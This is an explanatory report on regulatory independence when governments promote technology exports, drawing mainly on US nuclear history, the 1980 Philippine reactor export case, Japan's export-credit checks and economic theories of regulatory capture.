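# Independence of safety regulators when the state promotes its technology exporters

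## What regulatory independence means and why exports test it

Regulatory independence is a public safety authority's ability to decide cases on safety grounds even when the government or the company concerned would prefer a different answer. It comes under strain when the government also helps sell the technology abroad. Heads of government announce reactor and aircraft contracts on state visits, public banks lend foreign customers the purchase price, and in some countries the state owns part or all of the manufacturer. Governments have recently begun to give AI developers similar diplomatic help. Most of the evidence on how such support affects safety enforcement comes from nuclear power, which governments have both promoted and regulated since the 1950s.

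Take a simple case. A prime minister has just announced the sale of two reactors to another country. A month later an inspector at the factory finds that the steel in one pressure vessel, the thick container that holds the reactor core, is weaker than the specification allows. The inspector works for an agency whose head the prime minister appointed. Whether the vessel ships anyway depends on four steps:

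1. Authority: does the law let the agency examine a product that will never operate at home?
2. Detection: do its inspectors have the access, the skill and the money to find the defect?
3. Publication: can the agency tell the public, and above all the customer, what it found?
4. Stopping: can it hold back the delivery, and does the order stand once ministers hear of it?

A failure at any of these lets the vessel through, but the remedies have little in common. A parliament can grant authority quickly, while building the capacity to detect problems takes money and years of hiring. A regulator with ample money and staff may still be unable to publish what it finds.

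In this report, a safety regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce safety requirements, for example by refusing a licence or ordering a halt. A testing body also evaluates products, but it can only publish its findings, not order a change or a halt. A state-backed exporter is a company whose foreign sales the government supports. The government's interest in those sales depends on the form of support. As an owner it wants dividends, as a lender it wants its loan repaid, and as a diplomatic backer it has made promises to another government. The home state is the country where the exporter is based, and the importing state is the country where the product operates and people live near it.

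The home state gains jobs, revenue and diplomatic credit from a sale, while most of the harm from a defect falls on people in the importing state, who have no vote in the home state's elections. The home government still has some reason to care about safety, because a bad accident abroad would ruin the exporter's name. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the official history of the US nuclear regulator, reports that American promoters of nuclear power already reasoned this way in the 1950s, knowing that one accident could set the whole industry back by years. But the wish to protect a reputation is a reason to fix defects quietly, not to publish them.

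### Capture, direction and the dual mandate

People who complain that a regulator lacks independence may mean regulatory capture, government direction or a dual mandate. In regulatory capture, an industry causes its regulator to shift consistently away from the public interest and towards the industry's, though scholars disagree about how. A government can direct a regulator without any effort from the company. For example, a minister who wants a reactor sale because it would cement an alliance may let the regulator know. Under a dual mandate, the law requires one body both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety, so officials need no outside pressure to weigh sales against safety, because doing so is part of their job.

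Confusing these problems leads to the wrong remedy. Splitting an agency ends a dual mandate, but it does nothing about ministers who pressure the new regulator or engineers who hope to work for the manufacturer. When the same government owns the company and funds the regulator, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the company has captured the regulator or the government is directing it.

Formal independence consists of legal protections against outside pressure, such as fixed terms, limits on dismissal, separate funding and a separate ministry. Independence in practice is the regulator's ability to decide against the wishes of the government or the company. Only actual cases can show whether a regulator has that ability. Years without conflict are poor evidence, because a regulator that has never decided against its government may never have had a reason to.

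### One commission with two jobs

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the classic example of a dual mandate. Congress created it in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly for weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technology to private firms and left the AEC responsible for building weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards.

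Foreign rivalry helped produce the 1954 Act, which Walker and Wellock trace mostly to a wish to keep American leadership and prestige when Britain and the Soviet Union were close behind. Commissioner Thomas Murray had warned in 1953 that countries that needed energy would gravitate towards the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race". American vendors looked forward to selling abroad, where the need for new sources of power was more pressing.

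The problem appeared within two years. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor (a design meant to produce more fuel than it consumes) on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported internally that it had too little information to assure the agency that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

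Murray revealed the panel's doubts to Congress the next day. When the AEC's oversight committee asked for the report, the AEC offered it only if the committee kept it confidential, and it refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. In August the commissioners voted three to one to issue a construction permit, adding the word "conditional". Harold Vance, who voted with the majority, conceded that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

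In this case the commission detected the safety problem but neither published its findings nor stopped the project. The consortium had little need to capture the regulator, because the commissioners wanted the reactor as proof that their own demonstration programme was succeeding. Michigan was in roughly the position of an importing state. It was a separate government with residents near the site, and it asked the commission, which controlled the licence, for its safety findings but did not get them.

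Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the expert panel in law, making the panel's reports on licensing cases public and requiring a hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three reforms but accepted them because they were attached to an insurance bill it badly wanted. Congressional staff also considered splitting the agency but advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people to a purely regulatory body.

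The AEC still withheld other bad news, even though the panel's reports were public. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at its Idaho test site tested emergency core cooling, the system that floods a reactor core if a pipe breaks and the normal coolant escapes. They heated a simulated core electrically, let the water out through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model core was 9 inches long, against 144 inches in a power reactor, and the channels differed too, so the tests were far from conclusive about working plants. But they cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict such an accident.

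The AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from its oversight committee, while it drew up interim requirements. These in effect capped the heat that reactors could generate, which lowered power at some plants. So the AEC went some way towards stopping but failed badly at publication. Walker and Wellock attribute the secrecy to fear that a public debate would slow licensing and weaken support in Congress for the breeder programme. The eventual hearings took 135 days, and the resulting rule made small but important changes to the interim version. The AEC had earlier weakened its own detection by moving money from safety research on existing reactors to the breeder, despite complaints from its regulatory staff.

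The AEC's duty to promote nuclear power also limited its authority as a regulator. In the late 1960s, critics wanted the AEC to control the warm water that nuclear plants discharged into rivers and lakes. It replied that the law let it regulate only radiation, and the courts agreed. But when members of Congress proposed to extend its powers, the AEC opposed the bills unless fossil-fuel plants faced the same conditions, because it feared putting nuclear power at a competitive disadvantage. A regulator with no promotional duty would have had little reason to protect nuclear power's competitive position.

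Walker and Wellock wrote for the AEC's successor agency, and their history does not set out to condemn the AEC. They credit its regulatory staff with imposing requirements that the industry resisted, and they judge that the AEC saw industrial growth as more immediate than regulation but never as more important. If they are right, the case against dual mandates is stronger than it would be if the officials had been corrupt, because conscientious people made these decisions.

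### What the 1974 split settled, and what it left open

By the early 1970s critics were comparing the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse. The Senate Committee on Government Operations reported in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) that regulation accounted for $54 million of the $386 million budgeted for civilian reactor development and regulation combined in fiscal year 1974. The regulatory division had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 staff and one laboratory, worth $1.7 million, while the agency's technical facilities were worth $9.7 billion.

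The final push for separation came from the energy crisis of 1973–1974 and had less to do with safety. President Nixon asked Congress for a separate licensing agency partly because he hoped it would approve plants faster. People who thought the AEC was too lax and people who thought it was too slow therefore both supported separation. President Ford signed the law on October 11, 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate research and development agency both opened on January 19, 1975, and the research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the two successor bodies.

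The U.S. Congress declared in the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* that separating licensing from the AEC's other functions was in the public interest. The Act, as later amended, gives the NRC five commissioners with five-year terms, no more than three of them from one party, whom the President may remove for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. It also gives the NRC a research office. Until then, outside contractors had done the regulators' safety research, mostly in AEC-owned laboratories. Perhaps the largest gain was that the NRC makes the final decision on licensing. Under the AEC, commissioners who also had a reactor programme to run could overrule the regulatory staff.

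Nearly all of the new commission's personnel nevertheless came from the old regulatory division. They brought some of the promotional outlook with them, and it still influenced the NRC's practice at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The President chooses which commissioner serves as chairman and can remove them from that post at will, and the chairman supervises the staff and spending. Although the NRC is formally independent, its independence in practice is still disputed. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a think-tank history of attempts to reform the NRC, credits the current round of reform with real gains in efficiency but warns that further changes could undermine the commission's independence unless they are carefully targeted.

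After the split, promotion continued in another office of the same government. The U.S. Congress listed a stronger position in international trade among the general aims of the Act that created the NRC, and named export market potential as one reason to favour an energy source. The NRC has no duty to pursue these aims, but the President, who appoints its members, is responsible for them. The new commission worked on exports from its first months, and Walker and Wellock describe that work as keeping nuclear materials from spreading weapons or reaching terrorists. The safe operation of American reactors abroad was a separate issue.

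### The international rule

Twenty years later, the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which states adopted in Vienna on June 17, made separation an international obligation. Article 8(2) requires each party to take appropriate steps to ensure an "effective separation" between the functions of its regulator and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Article 8(1) requires that the regulator have adequate authority, competence, money and staff. The Convention defines a regulatory body by its legal power to grant licences and to regulate, so a body that only carries out tests would not qualify.

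The Convention's wording is looser than it sounds. It calls for a separation of functions but does not mention ministers, dismissals or who sets the budget. Although Japan was a party to the Convention, it kept its nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The Convention is enforced by peer review. Each state reports on what it has done, and the others may question it at meetings no more than three years apart.

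The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes the main international nuclear safety standards, asks for more in GSR Part 1, its general standard on government and regulation. In Requirement 4, it calls on governments to ensure that the regulator is effectively independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate from entities whose responsibilities or interests could unduly influence it. In the detailed provisions, it also calls for the regulator to be free from political and economic pressure, including from government departments. GSR Part 1 therefore covers direction by the government, which Article 8(2) addresses only indirectly, but as a standard it does not bind states as a treaty does.

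Neither text settles who checks an export. The preamble of the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* places responsibility for safety with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant, and Article 2 limits each party's "nuclear installations" to plants under its own jurisdiction. In the case of the weak pressure vessel, this puts almost every duty on the importing state. Its regulator must license the plant, review the safety assessment before construction and inspect the result, and the licence holder there carries prime responsibility. The home state must see that important operating experience from its own plants reaches other regulators. This would help if a reactor of the same design had shown the same fault at home, but a flaw in a vessel that has never left the factory does not count as operating experience.

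The home regulator can inspect the vessel if national law allows it, but the Convention does not require it to. An importing state with a small, new regulator may assume that the home regulator has inspected the vessel. If that assumption is wrong, the vessel can go into service without any public body having inspected it, even though the home state has complied with the Convention.

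## Who has the authority to check an exported product

An independent regulator may still have no say over an export, because independence protects only the decisions that the law assigns to the regulator. The Convention on Nuclear Safety leaves a weak pressure vessel in an exported reactor almost entirely to the importing state, so the power of the exporting country's regulator to act on it depends on national law. In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to export a reactor. But in 1980 a majority of the NRC's commissioners decided not to examine the safety of a reactor that Westinghouse was selling to the Philippines.

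### The reactor at Napot Point

On June 17, 1974, the Philippine government undertook, through its National Power Corporation, to buy the country's first nuclear plant from Westinghouse. The 620-megawatt plant was to be built at Napot Point in Bataan, on the island of Luzon. In January 1976 the Export-Import Bank of the United States, a federal agency that helps foreign customers pay for American goods, authorised more than $600 million in loans and loan guarantees for the plant. Westinghouse applied to a separate part of the US government for an export licence only that November, according to the chronology in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1981), the D.C. Circuit appeal court ruling that upheld the licence.

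*D.C. Circuit Upholds Nuclear Export to Philippines* (1981), a law journal comment by a lawyer for one of the licence's opponents, places the reactor site 45 miles from Manila and within five miles of Mount Natib, a volcano considered active by American standards. The comment adds that the NRC had never licensed a reactor of similar design, so the Philippines could not point to an American licence for a similar plant. The Subic Bay naval base was about 12 miles away and Clark Air Force Base about 40, and the two bases had some 32,000 American service members.

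While the application was pending, Congress rewrote the export procedure in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, whose main purpose was to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Act, the Departments of State, Defense, Commerce and Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reviewed an application while the NRC conducted its own review. If the executive branch opposed the export, the NRC could not license it. If the executive branch approved, the NRC still had to determine that the sale met a list of conditions against weapons use. It also had to find that the export would not be "inimical" to American defence and security, or to "the health and safety of the public", and much of the dispute was about who counted as the public.

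The Act also limited how long the NRC could hold up an export. After receiving the executive branch's views, the NRC had sixty days to decide or explain the delay, although public proceedings extended the deadline. After sixty more days, the President could take the application away from the NRC and authorise the export by executive order, but only after finding that further delay would be excessive and that withholding the reactor would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger national security. The President could also authorise an export that the NRC had declined to license, and Congress then had sixty days to block the order. The President could therefore overrule an NRC refusal, but doing so publicly and having to defend the decision in Congress could be embarrassing.

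The executive branch took almost three years to settle its position. It recommended the licence in December 1977, but six weeks later the State Department asked the NRC to wait while it re-examined the earthquake risk, the nearby bases and allegations of improprieties in the contract. Meanwhile, construction continued at Napot Point with materials that needed no NRC licence. The Philippine Atomic Energy Commission, the country's regulator, called in the IAEA and a specially convened panel, the Puno Commission. Judge Spottswood Robinson of the D.C. Circuit later noted that the IAEA had found the volcanic and earthquake hazards inadequately assessed, and that a commission appointed by the Philippine government feared serious design flaws.

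In August 1979 Westinghouse sued to force a decision on its licence to export a reactor to the Philippines. Ten days later the State Department agreed to take final action within five weeks, and the court dismissed the suit, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Westinghouse Electric Corp. v. Hendrie* (1979) records. On September 28 the executive branch recommended granting the licence and sent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a short environmental review, which covered the site and the Philippine regulatory process. By then the State Department had completed the only extensive technical evaluation of the reactor that any American body would make.

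### How the commissioners divided

The NRC issued the licence on May 6, 1980. In a separate order, it said it would consider the health, safety and environmental effects of exported reactors only if those effects reached US territory or the "global commons", meaning the high seas, Antarctica and the parts of the atmosphere outside any country's jurisdiction.

The NRC (1981) told a congressman that the commissioners had split three to two on this question, but its *Memorandum and Order* (1980) gives the formal vote as two to one. Richard Kennedy, who was in the majority, had approved the order earlier that day but missed the meeting, which left two commissioners on each side. Peter Bradford, who opposed the order, did not vote, so that the commission could proceed without delay.

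Kennedy and Joseph Hendrie argued mainly from the law. American courts presume that a federal statute covers only conduct within the United States, or conduct with effects there, unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. The two found no such indication and concluded that the NRC had no jurisdiction over effects on Filipinos. They accepted that the law allowed them to consider the danger to Americans at Subic Bay and Clark, but declined to do so as a matter of policy, reasoning that the executive branch would assess that danger anyway and that a fuller review might intrude on Philippine sovereignty. For US territory and the global commons, they relied largely on general studies the government already had and judged that even a meltdown would have an "extremely small" effect there.

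Victor Gilinsky cast the third vote, for reasons that had less to do with jurisdiction. He thought that a reactor's safety depended above all on how well its managers and operators were trained and how they ran it. He wrote that the NRC was in no position to "go to the heart of the safety issue" for a reactor abroad, and so should not make favourable safety findings a condition of export.

John Ahearne, the chairman, agreed that the NRC had no jurisdiction over effects on the Philippine public. He dissented because he wanted a limited review of the available information about risks to American interests there. NRC records quote him as saying at a January meeting that the commission ought to obtain whatever information was available, though less than it would require for a domestic site. He abstained on the licence itself, explaining that the commission had only just settled what it should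 examine and that he could not judge that question and the export at the same time, though he suspected that the export would pass.

Only Bradford voted against the licence. He believed that the NRC's duties to national security and to Americans living overseas both called for a fuller review, and that a foreign accident as severe as Three Mile Island would damage American security. Unlike Gilinsky, he thought that having little control over how the Philippines ran the plant was a reason for the United States to at least give advice at the outset on the safety of the site, the design and the regulatory programme. He did not think this would be much more intrusive than the checks on weapons use that the NRC already made, and he expected a review to stop a sale only in the most extraordinary case.

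Ahearne (1980), in *Statement of John F. Ahearne*, gave a House subcommittee the practical reasons for the commission's position the next day. NRC experts could not visit a foreign site or verify data about it unless the government there agreed. They could review a design on paper, but customers often bought only some of their equipment from the United States, so reviewers would have to work out how the American parts fitted with parts from elsewhere. Once the reactor had shipped, the NRC could not inspect its construction or operation, and it would never control who ran the plant. A partial review might even do harm by giving the impression that the NRC was vouching for the finished plant, and the importing state might then spend less on its own regulator.

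An export licence can give false assurance whether or not it follows a safety review, especially to a country building its first reactor. Even without a review, a foreign official who sees a licence from America's nuclear safety regulator, the NRC, may well assume the regulator has judged the reactor safe. The NRC could have reduced the danger in either case by publishing exactly what it had and had not examined.

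Bradford's proposal also avoids much of the sovereignty problem. He wanted the NRC to look for defects and tell the customer about them, while letting the Philippines decide whether to buy. An importing state keeps its authority because it can ignore such advice. Cost is the harder objection. The NRC then spent about ten person-years annually on all its help to foreign regulators, and Ahearne told Congress not to expect much more because budgets were tight and domestic regulation came first.

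The Philippines got an information agreement, which the two sides reached on April 28, eight days before the NRC issued the licence. Under it, the NRC would send its guidelines, its documents on Three Mile Island and any information the Philippine regulator requested, an arrangement most useful to a regulator that already knows what to ask for.

### What the appeal court held

A coalition of American and Filipino environmental groups challenged the licence in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. They argued that the NRC could not find the export harmless to public health or national security without considering the danger to Filipinos and to the American bases. They also argued that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a detailed impact statement for major federal actions, applied to the plant's surroundings in the Philippines. The D.C. Circuit rejected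 both arguments on March 30, 1981. Two judges decided the case after the third withdrew, and they agreed on the result but on little else.

Judge Malcolm Wilkey thought the court should interpret the statutes for itself. He found the law inconclusive and held that it did not oblige the NRC to evaluate effects in the Philippines. He wrote that making a licence conditional on American safety standards would direct another nation's choices about as effectively as a law aimed at that nation. He also gave great weight to the purpose of the 1978 Act, in which Congress had wanted the United States to be a reliable supplier so that customers would accept American conditions against weapons use and not turn to less careful sellers. In Wilkey's reading, Congress therefore did not want licensing to become so arduous that American companies lost their foreign customers, who would then also lose the safety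 standards built into American products.

This reasoning brings sales back into a safety decision. The NRC had no duty to promote exports, but Wilkey read a commercial aim into the export law the agency applied. If a sale counts as a gain for safety merely because the seller is American, the case for examining the product weakens when a foreign rival is competing closely for the sale.

Robinson disagreed. He pointed out that nothing before the court showed American plants to be safer than others, and that this reactor's original design had serious flaws. He also rejected the idea that a review would apply American law abroad, since the NRC would be deciding in the United States whether an American company could ship a product. He thought it "inherently wrong" that the State Department had done the extensive technical work while the NRC left its own expertise largely unused. In answer to Gilinsky's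 point, he added that good maintenance alone could not overcome a poor design or a flawed component.

Robinson still upheld the licence. The statutes were unclear, and in his view courts had to defer to the agency that administered them unless there were compelling signs that it was wrong. He would have preferred the NRC to look beyond the weapons conditions in "unusual circumstances", and he thought the first reactor near American bases in a region of earthquakes and volcanoes was plainly unusual. Wilkey disagreed that it was unusual, because the United States had bases near reactors in other countries and earthquakes occur all over the world. Wilkey also held that the environmental law did not apply to nuclear export licences. Robinson avoided that general question and reasoned that an impact statement, which the NRC's staff expected to take two years, might not fit within Congress's deadlines.

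Both judges nevertheless gave the NRC more authority than Kennedy and Hendrie had claimed for it. Wilkey wrote that the NRC could consider foreign effects and, in unusual circumstances, could even refuse a licence because of them. Robinson thought that some cases might require the NRC to assess foreign effects, and he left it to identify those cases. The ruling thus allowed the NRC to leave foreign effects out of its reviews but did not require it to. *Nuclear power plant licensing*, a law journal article on the case, similarly concluded that the decision did not set a precedent against future safety reviews of exports. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Nuclear Export to Philippines* described the ruling as so fragile that the next court to face the environmental question would probably start afresh.

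The importing government had its own conflict of interest. The Philippine government owned the customer, and its energy plans depended on the plant. President Ferdinand Marcos was ruling under martial law when the NRC made its decision. His government told the NRC that it would oppose a comprehensive American review, and told the court that such a review would intrude on its internal affairs. According to opponents of the licence, it also suppressed domestic protests against the reactor. By deferring to Philippine sovereignty, Wilkey in practice deferred to the buyer, even though the Philippine Movement for Environmental Protection was among the groups asking for a review.

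The Philippines finished the plant in the mid-1980s but never ran it. Corazon Aquino's government, which replaced Marcos in February 1986, shelved it after the Chernobyl accident that April. The plant therefore has no operating record that could show whether Bradford's review would have caught anything important.

### The American rule today

The NRC kept to its position later in 1980, when it denied a hearing in a further *Memorandum and Order* to two groups that challenged the export of two reactors to South Korea. Its regulations now state the limit explicitly. Under the *Export licensing criteria* in the eCFR, the government's online version of the Code of Federal Regulations, as of July 10, 2026, a reactor export must not pose an unreasonable risk to public health and safety "in the United States". For most lesser nuclear equipment, the criteria contain no health and safety test, only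 the weapons conditions and the test of national defence and security.

The same regulation treats some smaller exports more strictly. Before the NRC licenses an export of certain radioactive materials, such as the larger sources used in medicine and industry, it must consider whether the importing country has the technical capability, resources and regulatory structure to manage them safely and securely. For radioactive waste, the receiving country must itself find that it can manage and dispose of the waste. The NRC therefore already assesses foreign regulators for exports of radioactive sources, and it can do so without inspecting a site abroad. Some of Ahearne's practical objections would still apply to a full review of a reactor, but they hardly explain why the rule doesn't require the NRC to consider the same factors for a country importing one.

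Recent work on the export rules has dealt with other matters. The NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Preparations for the Export of Advanced Reactors* describes a staff review of whether the rules were ready for new reactor types. The staff asked whether export controls covered all the components and materials, and recommended clarifications, such as naming fuel cladding in general instead of zirconium tubes. They also advised keeping the highest level of scrutiny, in which both the commissioners and the executive branch review an application, but they would still apply the existing criteria.

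President Trump's May 2025 order to overhaul the NRC's regulations led to a wider revision. In a statement marking the order's first anniversary, the NRC (2026) said the export rule aimed to "streamline" exports of reactor equipment and materials. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists it as going straight to a final rule, with no proposed version for public comment. In March 2026 the target date was June 18, but by September 1 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed August 27. The aim of streamlining exports gives little reason to expect a new safety review for the importing state's benefit. An American regulator applying the July text to the weak pressure vessel would ask whether it endangered people in the United States. If the vessel was going to a plant on the other side of the world,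 the answer would almost certainly be no.

### Checks attached to export credit

A government that lends a buyer the purchase price can set safety conditions even where its regulator has no power over the export. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has a shared standard for such conditions called the Common Approaches. Under this non-binding recommendation, export credit agencies should classify projects by the harm they could do to people and the environment, and should examine the most hazardous ones, including nuclear power stations, most closely before committing support. The recommendation does not require a nuclear regulator to take part.

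Japan set out its version in the Ministerial Conference on Nuclear Power's *Guidelines on Implementation of Confirmation on Due Considerations of Safety Measures, etc* (2015). The guidelines, which ministers adopted on October 6 that year, cite the 2001 text of the Common Approaches. A check began when a public lender, the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, or a public insurer, Nippon Export and Investment Insurance, asked for one before supporting an export of major nuclear equipment.

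Five senior officials considered the request at a review session. The chair came from the Cabinet Office, one member came from the Cabinet Secretariat and one from the Ministry of Finance. The other two came from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which had promoted nuclear power while housing the old regulator. One represented METI's trade bureau, and the other represented its manufacturing bureau and drafted the part of the assessment that dealt with the manufacturer.

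Officials at the session filled in a survey sheet of mostly yes-or-no questions. For the importing state, they recorded whether it had joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, whether it had a nuclear regulator and standards for siting, design and operation, and whether it had a system for compensating accident victims. For the supplier, they recorded whether the contract required design, manufacturing and quality assurance to international standards, and whether the supplier offered maintenance and training or would provide them on request. If the credit was for a new power reactor, they also recorded whether IAEA experts had been involved in choosing the site and whether the IAEA had reviewed the design. Approval by a developed country's regulator, or a record of use in a developed country, could substitute for the IAEA's design review.

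Several of these questions are sensible, including some that the NRC declined to ask in 1980. The officials also had to consult more than one outside specialist on certain points, such as how the importing state applied IAEA standards in practice. But the sheet did not require anyone to examine the equipment, and the evidence for manufacturing quality was the contract and its technical specifications. The supplier of the weak pressure vessel could attach a contract that demanded sound steel, and the officials could truthfully answer yes.

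The chair had to send the result to the lender or insurer within five months of the request, unless there were exceptional circumstances. The session's task was to verify facts and pass them on, and the guidelines specify no consequence for a negative result. The Cabinet Office then had to publish the sheet and an outline of the discussion, but only after the institution had provided the credit. People living near the site could therefore read the assessment only after it was too late to influence the loan. If the lender refused, the guidelines did not require publication, so another country considering the same equipment might never learn about the problem.

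The guidelines exempted spare parts and repair items that an already checked contract had anticipated, as well as any export that was worth less than 1.5 billion yen and had a repayment period of under two years. A larger gap was that officials did not check an export if the customer needed neither a public loan nor public insurance. Such gaps had already let exports go unchecked before 2015. Japanese companies exported nuclear equipment worth 124.8 billion yen from 2003 to 2012, and 51.1 billion yen's worth, about 41 percent, went unchecked, according to a 2013 finding.

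The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), Japan's independent regulator, created after Fukushima, had no seat in the review session, and the guidelines gave it no vote on the outcome. The chair could ask a senior official in the NRA's secretariat for information about the importing state's national report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the summary reports of the Convention's review meetings, and IAEA reviews of the importing state's regulator. None of this information concerned the equipment being exported.

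The guidelines do not explain why the NRA had such a small part. The most likely reason is to keep regulation separate from promotion, since an agency that clears exports for a state lender helps to sell them. That separation is reasonable, and it would protect the NRA from pressure to approve a sale. But it left the judgment to officials whose ministries had an interest in exports, and excluded the public body best able to assess a reactor component. Robinson's complaint about the State Department and the NRC applies here too.

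The French government asked its nuclear regulator, then named the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire, for an opinion on the EPR1200, a reactor designed for export, and received it in 2023. Safety specialists therefore examined the design itself, whereas the Japanese officials had looked for evidence that somebody else had approved it. The opinion also gave importing states a safety assessment to read before signing a contract, which neither the NRC's licence nor Japan's survey sheet did.

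Under French law, however, such an opinion is advisory and does not authorise anyone to build the reactor. The importing state's regulator must still make its own decision about each plant and site. A favourable opinion on a design also does not show whether the steel in a vessel made years later is sound. If the French regulator had found the design inadequate, its opinion alone would not have prevented the government from supporting a sale.

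## How export promotion changes the decision to enforce

Even if the law lets the home regulator hold back the weak pressure vessel, its officials may choose not to. Economists and legal scholars have several explanations for why public bodies enforce less than the public would want, nearly all developed for industries that sell at home. Most of these explanations apply more strongly to exports.

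### Votes, secrets and goals that are hard to measure

The best-known account of regulatory capture is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which treats regulation as something that politicians supply and industries buy with votes and resources such as campaign money. A favourable rule is worth so much to each firm in an industry that the firms will spend heavily to get it, but it costs each voter so little that few bother to find out about it. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which he thought cost consumers $5 billion or more a year and would have lost any direct and informed vote. But voters never voted on the quota alone, and a politician who refused such favours to ten large industries could expect all ten to back an opponent.

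The people who lost from the regulations Stigler studied could vote, and sometimes they could organise. He found that American states with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later, presumably because livestock farmers did not want to pay more for a vet. People living near an exported reactor cannot vote in the exporting state. Stigler touched on this briefly when he measured an occupation's political strength by its size and remarked that one would sometimes want to leave non-citizens out of the count. The foreign utility buying the reactor is organised and has money, but it also wants its plant on time.

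Stigler's evidence was thin. In the early 1930s, states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Stigler took this as a sign of the political power of farmers and railways. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that long rail hauls may simply reflect a sparse population, in which case heavy trucks would also endanger fewer people. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes the economist Sam Peltzman, who thinks Stigler's theory fits trucking and occupational licensing but has trouble explaining the environmental and other social regulation that was spreading when Stigler wrote. Businesses fought many of those rules and lost. A state-backed exporter, though, does not need to defeat a safety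 rule. It may even want a strict one to show customers, as long as it can get an exception for one late delivery.

A regulator can also help a company by keeping quiet. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models a legislature that relies on an agency to learn a firm's true costs. Sometimes the agency learns that the firm could produce more cheaply than it admits. The agency cannot invent evidence, but it can hide what it has and report that it found nothing. The firm then keeps the extra profit and can share some of it with the officials, for instance by hiring them later. The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for reporting, or by changing the firm's contract so that there is less profit to hide. In the model, an interest group has more power when it gains from the legislature's ignorance. A manufacturer that knows its steel is weak gains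 from the state's ignorance in much the same way.

Both remedies assume that the agency's political superiors want to know about the defect. A government that has just announced the sale may prefer not to know. Officials who report the defect might then expect a reprimand, and the company would not have to offer them anything to keep quiet.

Even honest officials under no pressure may neglect safety abroad. One reason comes from a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, which *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) draws on. In the model, a worker has several tasks, but the employer can accurately measure only some of them. If pay depends on the measurements, the worker puts more effort into the measurable tasks, and the others suffer when the tasks compete for the worker's time. The problem is smaller when doing one task well makes the others easier.

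Biber, a legal scholar, applied this to public agencies, which Congress rewards and punishes through budgets, hearings and changes to their powers. He concluded that agencies will underperform on goals that are hard to measure and conflict with easier ones, even if no industry has captured the agencies and their officials want exactly what Congress wants. One of his examples is the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, which had a legal duty to encourage both civil aviation and air safety "in and outside the United States".

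Export sales are easy to measure because each contract has a price and a delivery date, while an accident that an inspector prevented leaves almost nothing to count. Safety is even harder to measure abroad, because maintenance records and near-miss reports go to a foreign regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission's decision to move money from safety research to its breeder reactor fits this pattern, since a finished reactor is easy to see. Separating promotion from regulation does not stop ministers from judging the new regulator by how quickly it grants approvals, which is also easy to measure.

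### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much can depend on where the harm falls. Suppose the home state stops a delivery only if

p(Hd + w·Hf + q·R) > C

Here p is the chance that the defect causes an accident, Hd is the harm at home and Hf is the harm abroad. The weight w runs from 0, if the home state ignores harm to foreigners, to 1, if it counts that harm in full. R is the value of future sales that the exporter would lose if customers blamed its product, and q is the chance that investigators trace the accident to the product. C is the cost of repair and delay. All figures are illustrative, with p at 1 percent, Hd at $1 billion, Hf at $50 billion and C at $200 million.

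| Situation | w | q | R | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign harm counts in full | 1 | 1 | $10bn | $610m | Stop |
| Foreign harm counts for nothing | 0 | 1 | $10bn | $110m | Deliver |
| Foreign harm counts for nothing, more future sales | 0 | 1 | $25bn | $260m | Stop |
| As above, but investigators may miss the cause | 0 | 0.5 | $25bn | $135m | Deliver |

The home state in the second row would stop the same vessel if it were going to a domestic plant, because nearly all of the $51 billion in harm would then fall on its own citizens. With $10 billion in future sales at stake, it would stop the export if it gave harm to foreigners more than 0.18 times the weight it gives harm to its own citizens.

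The form of state support changes the figures. If the state lends money to the customer, an accident may leave the customer unable to repay, and that loss adds to the harm at home. A $5 billion loan would raise the expected loss in the second row from $110 million to $160 million, which is still too little to stop the delivery. A repayment guarantee from the importing government would reduce this effect. Diplomatic backing mostly raises the cost of delay, because a late vessel embarrasses the ministers who promised it. If avoiding that embarrassment were worth another $100 million to them, the state in the third row would deliver after all.

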